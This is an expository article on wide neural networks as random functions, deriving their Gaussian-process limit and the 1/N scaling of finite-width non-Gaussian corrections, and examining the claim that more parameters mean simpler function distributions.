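# Overparameterisation and the simplicity of the function distribution of wide neural networks

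## Neural networks as random draws from a distribution over functions

A neural network is a function built from many small units and controlled by adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the function fits a set of examples. In practice, a computer picks their starting values at random, so an untrained network is a random function, and running the same program with two random seeds produces two different functions. The network's layout, called its architecture, and the rule for picking the starting values together define a probability distribution over functions. Many authors call this function distribution the prior over functions, because it describes the network before it is trained on any data.

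As a neural network's layers grow wider, its function distribution approaches a Gaussian process, a kind of random function that statisticians understand very well. *Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory* (Halverson, Maiti and Stoner, 2020) concluded from this that networks with more parameters come from simpler distributions. This conclusion is narrower than an explanation of why very large networks predict so well.

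### A network with one hidden layer

Take an input $x$ made of $d$ numbers and a network that returns a single number. Between input and output sits one layer of $N$ hidden units, and $N$ is the width of the layer. Unit $i$ forms a weighted sum of the inputs, $w_i\cdot x$, and passes it through a fixed function $\sigma$, the activation. The output adds up the results with a second set of weights $a_i$:

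$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$$

*Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) uses this form and leaves out the constant offsets, or biases, that most real networks also have. Each unit has $d$ incoming weights and one outgoing weight, so the network has $p=N(d+1)$ parameters. The factor $1/\sqrt N$ keeps the typical size of the output from growing as units are added. Deeper networks feed each hidden layer into the next, but the number of hidden layers, $L$, is 1 here.

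For example, let $d=1$ and $N=2$, so that the network has four parameters, and let $\sigma$ be the ReLU activation, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the random draw gives incoming weights 1 and −0.5 and outgoing weights 0.4 and 2. The resulting function is a lopsided V that rises from zero on both sides, at a rate of 0.28 to the right and 0.71 to the left. A second draw might give incoming weights 0.5 and 1.5 and outgoing weights 1 and −1, which produce a function that is flat to the left of zero and falls to the right. Neither draw is special, so Halverson treats the output of one randomly initialised network as uninformative and studies averages over all the networks that the same rule could have produced.

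Another reason to think about functions rather than parameters is that different parameters can give the same function. Swapping the two hidden units, along with their weights, changes the list of parameters but not the function. With ten hidden units, there are 3,628,800 orderings, all giving the same function. Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*, point to this redundancy when they move from a prior over parameters to a prior over functions.

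### Looking at two or three inputs

A function has infinitely many values, so it is easier to study a distribution over functions by looking at a few inputs at a time. Suppose we draw thousands of random networks and, for each one, plot the pair $(f(x_1), f(x_2))$ of its outputs at two fixed inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The pairs form a cloud of points in the plane. If the cloud follows a two-dimensional bell curve, the two values are jointly Gaussian. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at every finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian.

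Two things fix a Gaussian process completely. One is its mean, which is zero here because the usual rules make positive and negative outgoing weights equally likely. The other is its kernel,

$$K(x,x')=\mathbb{E}[f(x)f(x')],$$

the average, over draws of the network, of the product of the values at two inputs. For two inputs the kernel supplies three numbers: the variance at $x_1$, the variance at $x_2$, and the covariance, which measures how far the two values move together. For three inputs it supplies six. Nothing else about a zero-mean Gaussian cloud remains to be specified.

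One kernel will be useful below. Halverson and colleagues designed a network, Gauss-net, whose kernel (biases aside) depends only on the distance between the inputs:

$$K(x,x')=C\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{|x-x'|^2}{2\xi^2}\right)$$

Inputs much closer together than the length $\xi$ get nearly the same value, and inputs much further apart get nearly unrelated ones.

At finite width the cloud is usually not quite Gaussian, and the kernel no longer captures everything. Cumulants measure the rest. At a single input where the variance is $K$, a zero-mean Gaussian always satisfies $\mathbb{E}[f^4]=3K^2$. The fourth cumulant is whatever the actual network has beyond that, $\mathbb{E}[f^4]-3K^2$, and dividing it by $K^2$ gives the excess kurtosis, a pure number. At two inputs the same idea gives

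$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_1)^2f(x_2)^2]-K(x_1,x_1)K(x_2,x_2)-2K(x_1,x_2)^2.$$

A cumulant is the part of an average of products that lower-order averages do not account for. For a Gaussian, every cumulant beyond the second order is zero. Physicists call cumulants connected correlation functions, and *Neural Network Field Theories* (2023) adopts this term. The only nonzero connected correlation function of an infinitely wide network is the two-point one.

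The other description starts from the probability density. Take its negative logarithm and drop the constant; the result is the log-density, which physicists call the action and write $S$. For two inputs with variance 1 and covariance $\rho$, a Gaussian has

$$S=\frac{f(x_1)^2-2\rho f(x_1)f(x_2)+f(x_2)^2}{2(1-\rho^2)}.$$

Only squares and products of two values appear, so the log-density is quadratic. The log-density of a non-Gaussian distribution has other terms, such as $g\,f(x_1)^4$ or $g\,f(x_1)^2f(x_2)^2$, and the coefficient $g$ of such a term is called a coupling. Roberts and Yaida (2021) base *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* on the fact that these couplings become small as networks become wide.

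Cumulants and the log-density carry much the same information, but cumulants are easier to obtain because one can estimate them by drawing networks and averaging. *Neural Network Field Theories* points out that when a network is defined by its architecture and its random weights, the log-density is not known in advance and has to be worked out.

### The claim of 2020

Halverson, Maiti and Stoner, physicists at Northeastern University, study neural networks with the methods that particle physicists use for weakly interacting fields. In a passage for machine-learning readers, they write that "neural networks with increasingly large numbers of parameters are drawn from increasingly simple distributions".

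Very wide networks are draws from a Gaussian process, by a version of the central limit theorem, and the corrections at finite width shrink in proportion to $1/N$. They noted that these two facts already implied the conclusion. They added an analysis using the renormalisation group, a technique that shows how the couplings change with the range of inputs over which the extra terms act. Under some choices of range, many of the extra terms become negligible. In their experiments, a single number was enough to correct the Gaussian predictions for finite-width networks to an excellent approximation.

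"Simple" here means that the log-density has few terms. The experiments covered only networks with one hidden layer and random, untrained weights, and the paper left learning to later work. The phrase "numbers of parameters" also refers to width specifically. Roberts and Yaida warn that adding parameters by stacking more layers at a fixed width makes the distribution hopelessly complicated.

### Why it surprises people who count parameters

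Statisticians have long treated the number of parameters as a measure of complexity. A straight line has two, a cubic has four, and a polynomial with as many coefficients as there are data points can pass through all of them, noise included. Modern networks are often overparameterised, meaning that they have more parameters than they need to fit their training data exactly, so on this view each extra unit makes them worse.

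Some formal measures of complexity also rise as networks grow. One is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a model can label in every possible yes-or-no pattern. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tracks such measures as network size increases. The VC dimension climbs steeply, while training error quickly falls to zero and performance on new data can keep improving. The paper's own measure of a trained network's effective dimension falls. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) calls the number of parameters only a coarse indicator of how complex a learning problem is.

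Wilson (2025) points out in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that some statisticians have worked with models of unlimited size since the 1990s. He calls parameter counting a poor proxy for complexity and says the distribution over functions that the parameters induce is what matters.

A box of steam contains far more molecules than anyone could track, yet thermodynamics describes its large-scale behaviour with a few quantities. Roberts and Yaida compare wide neural networks to such systems and describe a "principle of sparsity", by which most of the detail in the signals reaching a unit averages away when there are a great many of them. Specifying one wide network still takes all $p$ parameters, but specifying the distribution it was drawn from takes less information as the network gets wider.

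### A simple distribution need not produce simple functions

So far, "simple" has meant that the function distribution of a wide network has a shorter description. Readers can easily infer two further claims from this, but each needs different evidence. The first is that typical draws from the distribution are simpler functions, meaning smoother, less sensitive to changes in the input, or easier to compress. The second is that trained wide networks therefore generalise better, meaning they make fewer errors on data they have not seen.

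A distribution can be much simpler or more complex than the draws from it. One sentence completely describes the distribution of a million fair coin tosses, yet almost every sequence drawn from it is nearly incompressible. Conversely, a distribution over straight lines could give each of a thousand slopes its own irregular probability. Every draw would be a very simple function, but writing down the distribution would take a long table.

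Gaussian processes behave like the coin whenever the kernel is unfavourable. Halverson gives the length $\xi$ in the Gauss-net kernel as $\sqrt d$ divided by a constant that sets the spread of the incoming weights, so $\xi$ shrinks as that spread grows. If the weights are ten times larger, the typical function wiggles over distances ten times shorter. The log-density is still quadratic with the same number of terms, and only a constant in it changes.

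Something similar happens in real networks. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) sampled random ten-layer networks, treated each one as a yes-or-no function of a few bits, and measured the function's complexity by how well its string of answers compresses. Any single simple function was much more probable than any single complicated one, even in the chaotic regime, where the weights are large. But complicated functions are far more numerous, so in the chaotic regime most of the probability lay on functions of high complexity. A distribution can therefore "favour simple functions" individually and still usually produce complicated ones.

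The Gaussian process also appears in work on this bias, which may be why people conflate the statements. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) states in its title that random parameters tend to yield simple functions and that this explains generalisation. To calculate the probabilities of functions, the paper replaces the network with its Gaussian process. The frequencies of functions sampled from the two agreed extremely well, even when the network was far from infinitely wide. This agreement supports the calculation, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that widening creates the bias. If a network of modest width already gives functions nearly the same probabilities as the infinite one, most of the preference for simple functions was there before the extra units were added.

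Generalisation also depends on the data, and a Gaussian prior can suit the data badly. Wilson uses polynomials as an example. If every coefficient of a high-order polynomial has the same Gaussian spread, the resulting functions are unlikely to resemble the data, and a standard textbook concluded from this case that polynomials of intermediate order are best. The objection to high orders can disappear if the spread is smaller for higher-order terms. In both cases, a polynomial with independent Gaussian coefficients is exactly a Gaussian process with the same number of parameters, and only the kernel differs. Whether a kernel suits the task is part of a learner's inductive bias, its preference among functions that fit the training data equally well, and cannot be determined just from the log-density being quadratic.

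### A network that only draws straight lines

One example is plain enough to keep the three statements apart. Take the one-hidden-layer network and let the activation be the identity, $\sigma(z)=z$, so that each unit passes its weighted sum on unchanged. With a single input number the formula collapses to

$$f(x)=s\,x,\qquad s=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_iw_i.$$

Every draw is a straight line through the origin, whatever the width. (With $d$ input numbers, it is a linear function with $d$ slopes.) Since $f(2)$ is always twice $f(1)$, the pairs $(f(1), f(2))$ all lie on a line. The formula for $S$ at two inputs does not work in that case, so it is natural to study the log-density of the slope $s$ instead.

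Width changes only the distribution of the slope $s$. With one hidden unit and Gaussian weights, $s$ is a product of two Gaussian variables, and its density has a sharp spike at zero and heavy tails. With many units, the distribution is approximately Gaussian. It is therefore simpler in the 2020 sense, although the functions are straight lines at every width.

The extra units also do not help with a task that a straight line cannot do. This network is equivalent to a linear model, which Halverson uses as his example of an architecture too inexpressive for any interesting non-linear problem. Going from one hidden unit to a million raises the parameter count from two to two million, but the network still cannot represent $x^2$.

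## Why very wide networks become Gaussian processes

In the one-hidden-layer network, unit $i$ contributes $h_i(x)=a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$, and the output is the sum of these contributions over all $N$ units, divided by $\sqrt N$. The computer draws each unit's weights independently from the same distribution, so the $h_i$ are independent, identically distributed random functions. By the central limit theorem, a suitably scaled sum of many independent, identically distributed numbers with mean zero and finite variance is approximately Gaussian, even if the numbers themselves are not. Radford Neal applied this theorem to neural networks in his doctoral work at the University of Toronto in the mid-1990s.

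### The argument at a finite set of inputs

For two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, unit $i$ contributes the pair $(h_i(x_1),h_i(x_2))$. The two values in a pair are dependent because they share the same weights, but pairs from different units are independent. The multivariate central limit theorem allows any dependence within a pair, so the joint distribution of $(f(x_1),f(x_2))$ approaches a two-dimensional Gaussian as $N$ grows. The same argument works for any finite set of inputs that stays fixed as the width increases. The limit is therefore a Gaussian process, since its values at every finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian.

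*Neural Network Field Theories* derives the theorem for a single variable from two properties of cumulants. The cumulants of independent variables add up, and multiplying a variable by $c$ multiplies its $r$-th cumulant by $c^r$. Adding $N$ contributions therefore multiplies the $r$-th cumulant by $N$, and the factor $1/\sqrt N$ divides it by $N^{r/2}$:

$$\kappa_r(f)=\frac{\kappa_r(h)}{N^{r/2-1}}.$$

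For the variance, $r=2$, the powers of $N$ cancel. The fourth cumulant falls as $1/N$ and the sixth as $1/N^2$, so only the variance remains at infinite width. This derivation requires all the cumulants to be finite, although the theorem does not. It also relies on independence, without which the cumulants would not simply add.

### The kernel as an average over one hidden unit

In *Computing with Infinite Networks*, Williams called Neal's argument an existence proof because it shows that a limiting Gaussian process exists without giving its kernel. He then calculated the kernel for certain activations.

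The general formula takes only a few lines. The product $f(x)f(x')$ contains $N^2$ terms, one for each pair of hidden units. Outgoing weights are independent with mean zero, so the terms that pair two different units average to zero. The remaining $N$ terms all have the same average, and the factor $1/N$ in front cancels their number. If the outgoing weights have variance $\sigma_a^2$, then

$$K(x,x')=\sigma_a^2\,\mathbb{E}_w\big[\sigma(w\cdot x)\,\sigma(w\cdot x')\big],$$

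where $w$ is the vector of incoming weights of a single unit. Halverson points out that this formula is exact at every $N$. A network with three hidden units has the same kernel as one with three million, and the two differ only in their higher cumulants.

For ReLU, the average has a closed form, which Cho and Saul published in 2009. Suppose the incoming weights are independent Gaussians with variance 1, and let $\theta$ be the angle between the two inputs. Then

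$$K(x,x')=\frac{\sigma_a^2}{2\pi}\,|x|\,|x'|\,\big(\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big).$$

If $\sigma_a^2=2$ and two inputs of length 1 are 60 degrees apart, then $\theta=\pi/3$ and the bracket is $0.866+2.094\times0.5=1.913$. Dividing by $\pi$ gives $K=0.609$. The variance at each input is 1, so 0.609 is also the correlation between the two outputs. At a right angle the formula gives $1/\pi$, or 0.318. A direct calculation agrees, because the two weighted sums are then independent and the average of ReLU applied to a standard Gaussian is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Squaring that average and multiplying by $\sigma_a^2=2$ gives $1/\pi$. For inputs pointing in opposite directions the kernel is zero, because no unit is active for both.

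This last case explains the lopsided V that the two-unit network produced earlier. With a single input number, two positive inputs are at angle 0, and a positive and a negative input are at angle $\pi$. At any width, every sampled function is a pair of half-lines that meet at zero. The kernel makes their slopes uncorrelated, and at infinite width the slopes are jointly Gaussian, so they are also independent.

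### Deeper networks

Each unit in a second hidden layer forms a weighted sum of the first layer's outputs, just as the output of a one-hidden-layer network does, so its value should be nearly Gaussian too. But all the second-layer units take their inputs from the same first layer, which makes them dependent, and the central limit theorem for the next sum needs independent terms. *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* (Hanin, 2023) points out a slip in Neal's thesis, which treats two outputs of one network as independent because the weights leading into them are. The outputs become independent only in the infinite-width limit.

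Gaussian outgoing weights show why. Hold the hidden layer fixed and redraw only the $a_i$. The output at $x$ is then a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, so it is exactly Gaussian at any width, with variance

$$V(x)=\frac{\sigma_a^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(w_i\cdot x)^2.$$

Redrawing the hidden layer changes $V$, so the output over all draws is a mixture of bell curves with different spreads. Two outputs of the same network share one $V$, so when one is unusually large, the other is more likely to be large as well. But $V$ is an average over $N$ independent units, so by the law of large numbers it converges to its expected value as $N$ grows. In the limit, the mixture becomes a single bell curve and the two outputs become independent.

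Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, used this idea to work upwards from layer to layer. They let the first hidden layer become infinitely wide, then the second, and so on, so that every layer receives exactly Gaussian inputs. The kernel after $\ell$ hidden layers follows from the one before:

$$K^{(\ell)}(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(u)\,\sigma(v)\big].$$

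Here $u$ and $v$ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, variances $K^{(\ell-1)}(x,x)$ and $K^{(\ell-1)}(x',x')$, and covariance $K^{(\ell-1)}(x,x')$. The calculation uses only these three values from the layer below. Each bias has variance $\sigma_b^2$, and each weight has variance $\sigma_w^2$ divided by the width of the layer it comes from.

For ReLU, each step uses the formula above, with the correlation from the previous layer in place of $\cos\theta$. With no biases, $\sigma_w^2=2$ and $K^{(0)}(x,x')=x\cdot x'$, the variances for the same two inputs 60 degrees apart stay at 1, and their correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.609, 0.684 and 0.738 after one, two and three hidden layers. The function distribution is a Gaussian process at each of these depths, but with a different kernel.

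In practice, the layers of a network are all finite, rather than being made infinitely wide one at a time. None of them then receives exactly Gaussian inputs, and slow convergence in one layer could affect the layers after it. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) proves convergence to a Gaussian process for networks with Gaussian weights when all the hidden layers widen together, even at very different rates. The theorem requires a continuous activation that grows at most linearly, meaning that $|\sigma(u)|\le c+m|u|$ for some constants $c$ and $m$. ReLU and most other common activations satisfy this. The proof uses the fact that renumbering the units of a layer leaves their joint distribution unchanged, rather than assuming that the units are independent.

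Matthews and colleagues also checked the theorem numerically. They passed ten inputs through 2,000 random ReLU networks and compared the outputs with 2,000 draws from the corresponding Gaussian process. The gap between the two samples shrank as the networks got wider, whether the layers had equal widths or widened or narrowed towards the output. At a given width, the gap was larger for deeper networks.

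Hanin's proof drops the requirement that the weights be Gaussian. The weights must have mean zero, variance proportional to one over the width, and finite higher moments, and the activation's slope may grow as fast as a polynomial of any degree. He first takes Gaussian weights after the first layer and shows that the units of a deep layer are so weakly dependent that averages such as $V$ still converge. He then replaces the Gaussian weights with general ones and shows that the limit is the same. Hanin also proves that the networks converge as continuous functions on any closed, bounded region of input space, whereas Matthews and colleagues proved convergence on a countable set of inputs, which leaves out properties such as continuity.

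Two details of how the weights and biases are drawn still matter in Hanin's theorem. The first layer adds up only $d$ terms, one per input number, and $d$ does not grow, so the shape of the incoming weights' distribution affects the kernel. For example, if each incoming weight is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the ReLU kernel with $\sigma_a^2=2$ for the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ is 0.5, compared with 0.318 for Gaussian weights of the same variance. The distribution of the output bias also matters, because the bias is a single random number rather than a sum of many. If it is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the output at infinite width is a mixture of two Gaussians. Hanin therefore assumes Gaussian biases.

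### What has to grow in other architectures

Most modern networks are not just stacks of fully connected layers. For any architecture, Halverson asks whether it has some number $N$ that can grow so that the output becomes a sum of many independent, identically distributed functions.

A convolutional network, the traditional design for images, slides small filters across the picture and uses the same weights at every position. These shared weights make the values at different positions depend on each other, so a larger picture does not supply the independent terms. But each layer has many filters with independent weights, and each filter's output is called a channel. Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018) showed in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* that the network converges to a Gaussian process as the number of channels grows.

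In the attention layers of a transformer, the design behind current language models, each item in a sequence gathers information from the others. A layer runs several copies of this operation, called heads, side by side, and the number of heads has to grow for the layer to approach a Gaussian process. Halverson notes that practitioners usually divide a layer's total width among its heads, so adding heads without widening the layer makes each head smaller. *Neural Network Field Theories* lists further proofs for recurrent networks, graph convolutions, skip connections, pooling, and batch and layer normalisation.

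Greg Yang brought most of these cases into one framework, called tensor programs. A tensor program expresses a network's computation as a sequence of matrix multiplications and functions applied to one coordinate at a time. *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019) allows a program to reuse the same random matrix, as when a recurrent network applies the same weights at every time step. An earlier framework by Daniely and colleagues did not allow this and so could not express convolutional networks. Yang showed that the function distribution approaches a Gaussian process as the widths grow, provided that the final layer's weights are independent of all the others.

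The straight-line network from earlier shows what can happen without that condition. If each unit's outgoing weight is a copy of its incoming weight, the slope becomes $\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_i w_i^2$. With weights of variance 1, the average slope is $\sqrt N$, which grows without limit.

Yang's framework covers many more architectures than Hanin's theorem, which applies only to fully connected networks. But Hanin's theorem covers more weight distributions, and Hanin knew of no earlier proof that deep networks with non-Gaussian weights converge to the same limit.

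### Weights with infinite variance

The Cauchy distribution resembles a bell curve, but its tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite. The average of any number of independent Cauchy variables has the same distribution as one of them, so averaging never makes it Gaussian. If the outgoing weights are standard Cauchy variables and $1/N$ replaces $1/\sqrt N$ in front of the sum, then for a fixed hidden layer the output at $x$ is Cauchy, with a spread equal to the average of $|\sigma(w_i\cdot x)|$ over the hidden units. With ReLU, Gaussian incoming weights of variance 1 and an input of length 1, this average approaches about 0.40 as $N$ grows. The network therefore has an infinite-width limit, but its output in that limit is Cauchy, not Gaussian.

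The Gaussian ($\alpha=2$) and Cauchy ($\alpha=1$) distributions are both stable distributions, a family with an index $\alpha$ between 0 and 2. For a symmetric stable variable, the sum of $N$ independent copies, divided by $N^{1/\alpha}$, has the same distribution as a single copy. Der and Lee (2005), in *Beyond Gaussian Processes*, proved that networks with symmetric stable outgoing weights converge to stable processes, the counterparts of Gaussian processes for this family. *α-Stable Convergence of Heavy-/Light-Tailed Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* extends the result to deep networks. The weights need not be exactly stable, as long as their tails are heavy enough.

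Standard initialisation rules use weights with finite variance, so a network starts with heavy-tailed weights of infinite variance only if someone designs it that way. *Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2022) recounts that Neal considered such weights because he had observed that Gaussian weights make each hidden unit's contribution negligible, so that individual units no longer represent features of the data. With heavy-tailed weights, a few units can still dominate the sum however many there are. However, unbounded variance makes the calculation harder, and *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) contrasts these difficulties with the straightforward predictions available from a Gaussian process.

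An unusual activation can also cause infinite variance, even when every weight is Gaussian. Matthews and colleagues describe one that turns a standard Gaussian variable into a Cauchy variable. Their theorem assumes a straight-line bound on the activation, which excludes this case. The bound is not necessary for a Gaussian limit, though, because it also excludes the exponential activation of Gauss-net, which has a Gaussian limit with one hidden layer.

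### A hidden layer that stays narrow

Having many parameters does not make a network a Gaussian process if one layer stays narrow. Consider a network with a very wide layer, then a layer of $k$ units that pass on their weighted sums unchanged, then another very wide layer with ReLU, and finally the output. The part before the narrow layer behaves like a Gaussian process with $k$ outputs, and the part after it behaves like another Gaussian process that takes those outputs as its input. The composition of the two is a deep Gaussian process. Matthews and colleagues note that, despite the name, narrow intermediate layers keep its distribution from approaching that of a Gaussian process.

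The variance $V$ makes the departure easy to calculate. Choose the weights so that the narrow layer's values $z_1,\dots,z_k$ are independent with variance 1 at the input of interest. With suitable scaling in the second part, the output for given values is Gaussian with variance

$$V=\frac{z_1^2+\dots+z_k^2}{k}.$$

This is an average over $k$ terms, so it does not converge to a constant while $k$ stays fixed. With $k=1$, the output has the same distribution as a product of two independent Gaussian variables. Its variance is 1 and its fourth moment is 9, compared with 3 for a Gaussian, so its excess kurtosis is 6. For general $k$, the excess kurtosis is $6/k$. Making the two wide layers a thousand times wider multiplies the number of parameters by roughly a thousand but does not change the excess kurtosis. The 2020 claim about parameter counts therefore does not apply to parameters added around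 a bottleneck.

### Hidden units that depend on one another

A network can have a Gaussian limit even when its hidden units are dependent, as the units of deep layers are at any finite width. The limit depends on whether averages over the units still converge to fixed values as the width grows.

*Neural Network Field Theories* gives an example in which they do not. The output is $\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_i a_ih_i$, where the $a_i$ are independent Gaussian weights and the $h_i$ are the hidden units' values. A number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 controls the dependence (it has no connection to the index of a stable distribution). With probability $1-\alpha$, the $h_i$ are independent, and with probability $\alpha$ they all contain the same random shift $H$. If the weights and the independent parts of the $h_i$ have variance 1, the output has variance $1+\alpha$ and fourth cumulant

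$$\kappa_4=9\alpha-3\alpha^2+\frac{6+12\alpha}{N}.$$

Only the last term shrinks with width. At $\alpha=0.1$ and infinite width, the excess kurtosis is $0.87/1.21$, or about 0.72. Whenever the shift is present, the average of the $h_i^2$ approaches a value that depends on $H$, so the output remains a mixture of Gaussians with different variances. Training makes weights depend on one another, so we can't assume that a trained network keeps the independence of a fresh draw.

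### Why divide by the square root of the width

The factor $1/\sqrt N$ keeps the output's variance constant as the network widens. Many programs omit it from the network's formula and instead draw the outgoing weights with variance proportional to $1/N$, which produces the same function distribution. Matthews and colleagues do this and note that it agrees with most common initialisation rules. With neither adjustment, typical outputs would grow as $\sqrt N$.

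Dividing by $N$ instead of $\sqrt N$ makes the kernel of the initial outputs $N$ times smaller, so at a width of 10,000 a typical output is a hundred times smaller. At infinite width the initial function is zero everywhere. This is technically still a Gaussian process, with a kernel of zero, but it does not usefully describe a finite network.

Dividing every output by an extra factor of $\sqrt N$ does not change the shape of the distribution at any given width. It divides both the fourth cumulant and the squared variance by $N^2$, so the excess kurtosis stays the same. Before training, a network with the $1/N$ factor is a scaled-down copy of one with $1/\sqrt N$.

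Halverson scales the output by an unspecified power of $N$, then chooses that power so that the hidden units' values are finite at the start of training and both these values and the predictions change appreciably in a finite time. Two networks that differ only by a constant factor at initialisation can behave very differently by these criteria.

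## How non-Gaussianity shrinks as one over the width

A wide network is nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem, but the theorem does not give the size of the error at a width of 100 or 1,000. When the outgoing weights are symmetric around zero, the fourth cumulant is the lowest one that differs from its Gaussian value. As shown earlier, it falls as $1/N$ at a single input because cumulants add. Expanding the fourth moment term by term gives the same scaling for several inputs together and shows where the $1/N$ comes from.

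### Sorting the fourfold sum

Each unit contributes $h_i(x)=a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$ to a one-hidden-layer network, so the average product of four outputs is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_1)f(x_2)f(x_3)f(x_4)]=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j,k,l}\mathbb{E}[h_i(x_1)h_j(x_2)h_k(x_3)h_l(x_4)].$$

The sum has $N^4$ terms, and almost all of them are zero. Different units are independent and each $h_i$ has mean zero, so a term is zero whenever some unit appears in it exactly once. That leaves $N$ terms in which all four indices are equal and $3N(N-1)$ terms in which the indices match in two different pairs. With ten hidden units, 280 of the 10,000 terms are nonzero, and only 10 of those have all indices equal.

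There are three ways to pair four inputs. The pairing of $x_1$ with $x_2$ and $x_3$ with $x_4$ supplies $N(N-1)$ terms, each equal to $K(x_1,x_2)K(x_3,x_4)$. After division by $N^2$, this product has the coefficient $1-1/N$. In a Gaussian process with the same kernel, the coefficient would be exactly 1. The shortfall arises because the two pairs must use different units. Adding the terms with all indices equal and subtracting the Gaussian value gives the fourth cumulant,

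$$\kappa_4(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4)=\frac1N\Big(\mathbb{E}[h(x_1)h(x_2)h(x_3)h(x_4)]-K_{12}K_{34}-K_{13}K_{24}-K_{14}K_{23}\Big),$$

where $h$ is the contribution of any one unit and $K_{12}$ is short for $K(x_1,x_2)$. Nothing inside the large brackets depends on $N$. At a single input the formula reduces to $(\mathbb{E}[h^4]-3K^2)/N$.

Halverson and colleagues do this sorting for Gaussian outgoing weights and say the result also holds for deeper networks, with the values of the last hidden layer replacing those of the first. The power of $N$ carries over but the coefficient does not, because their calculation multiplies averages over different units as if the units were independent, which they are not in a deep layer. The omitted term is also of order $1/N$, and such terms build up from layer to layer.

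Since the kernel of a one-hidden-layer network is the same at every width, widening the network changes only these higher cumulants.

### Cumulants of every order

For Gaussian outgoing weights there is a shorter route, through $V$, the output's variance for a fixed hidden layer. The fourth cumulant is $3\,\mathrm{Var}(V)$. Nica and Ortmann (2026), in *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks*, give the exact formula for every order and any set of inputs. At a single input, the cumulant of order $2k$ is

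$$\kappa_{2k}(f)=(2k-1)(2k-3)\cdots 1\;\times\;\kappa_k(V).$$

The number in front is the number of ways to pair $2k$ objects, which is 3 for the fourth cumulant and 15 for the sixth. With one hidden layer, $V$ is an average of $N$ independent terms, so its $k$-th cumulant is proportional to $N^{-(k-1)}$. The output's fourth cumulant therefore falls as $1/N$, its sixth as $1/N^2$, its eighth as $1/N^3$, and so on.

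Sorting terms by their indices gives the same law. The product of $2k$ outputs carries a factor $N^{-k}$. After subtracting the products of lower-order averages, only terms with all indices equal remain, and there are $N$ choices for that common index, so the cumulant scales as $N^{1-k}$. Halverson and colleagues showed this for the fourth and sixth cumulants and conjectured the general law. For one hidden layer, it follows from the additivity of cumulants. Nica and Ortmann credit Hanin with a 2024 proof for fully connected networks of any fixed depth.

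This law applies to cumulants and not to the moments themselves. For the sixth moment at one input,

$$\mathbb{E}[f^6]=15K^3+15K\kappa_4+\kappa_6.$$

The Gaussian value is $15K^3$. The middle term is of order $1/N$ because it contains the fourth cumulant, so the sixth moment approaches its Gaussian value no faster than the fourth moment does. The $1/N^2$ behaviour becomes visible only after the fourth cumulant's contribution is subtracted. The eighth and higher moments also generally deviate from their Gaussian values by an amount of order $1/N$.

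### Numbers for two activations

Suppose all weights are standard Gaussian, there are no biases, and the input has length 1. With the identity activation, $h$ is a product of two independent standard Gaussians, like the output behind a one-unit bottleneck. The excess kurtosis of $h$ is 6, so that of the network is $6/N$.

With ReLU, the activation is zero half the time, so $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]=1/2$ and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^4]=3/2$. The variance of $h$ is $1/2$ and its fourth moment is $9/2$. The excess kurtosis is $(9/2-3/4)/(1/4)$ divided by $N$, or $15/N$.

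The table gives the sixth moment and sixth cumulant divided by the cube of the variance, so their values for a Gaussian are 15 and 0.

| Width | Excess kurtosis, identity | Excess kurtosis, ReLU | Sixth moment, ReLU | Sixth cumulant, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 44.1 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 17.3 | 0.066 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.015 | 15.23 | 0.00066 |

At a width of 10, the sixth moment of the ReLU network is almost three times its Gaussian value. Increasing the width from 100 to 1,000 divides the moment's deviation from its Gaussian value by ten and the sixth cumulant by a hundred.

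ReLU networks are further from Gaussian than linear ones because $V$ fluctuates more. The variance of $V$ divided by its squared mean is $2/N$ with the identity and $5/N$ with ReLU. Of the $5/N$, $4/N$ comes from variation in the size of the active units' values and $1/N$ from variation in the number of active units.

The distribution of the outgoing weights affects the coefficient of $1/N$ just as much, although the $1/N$ scaling itself is general. If each outgoing weight is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability instead of Gaussian, the ReLU network's excess kurtosis drops from $15/N$ to $3/N$. The identity network's excess kurtosis drops to zero at every width, because a Gaussian variable multiplied by a random sign is still Gaussian. If the input is a single number, the identity network's outputs at all inputs are also jointly Gaussian, even with one hidden unit, because $f(x)=sx$ with a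 Gaussian slope $s$.

Checking the output at only one input can also miss non-Gaussianity. If the outgoing weights are Gaussian and the activation returns only the sign of its argument, then $V$ is constant and the output at any one input is exactly Gaussian at every width. The outputs at two inputs are still not jointly Gaussian at finite width, because their covariance depends on how many units give the two inputs the same sign, and this number varies from draw to draw.

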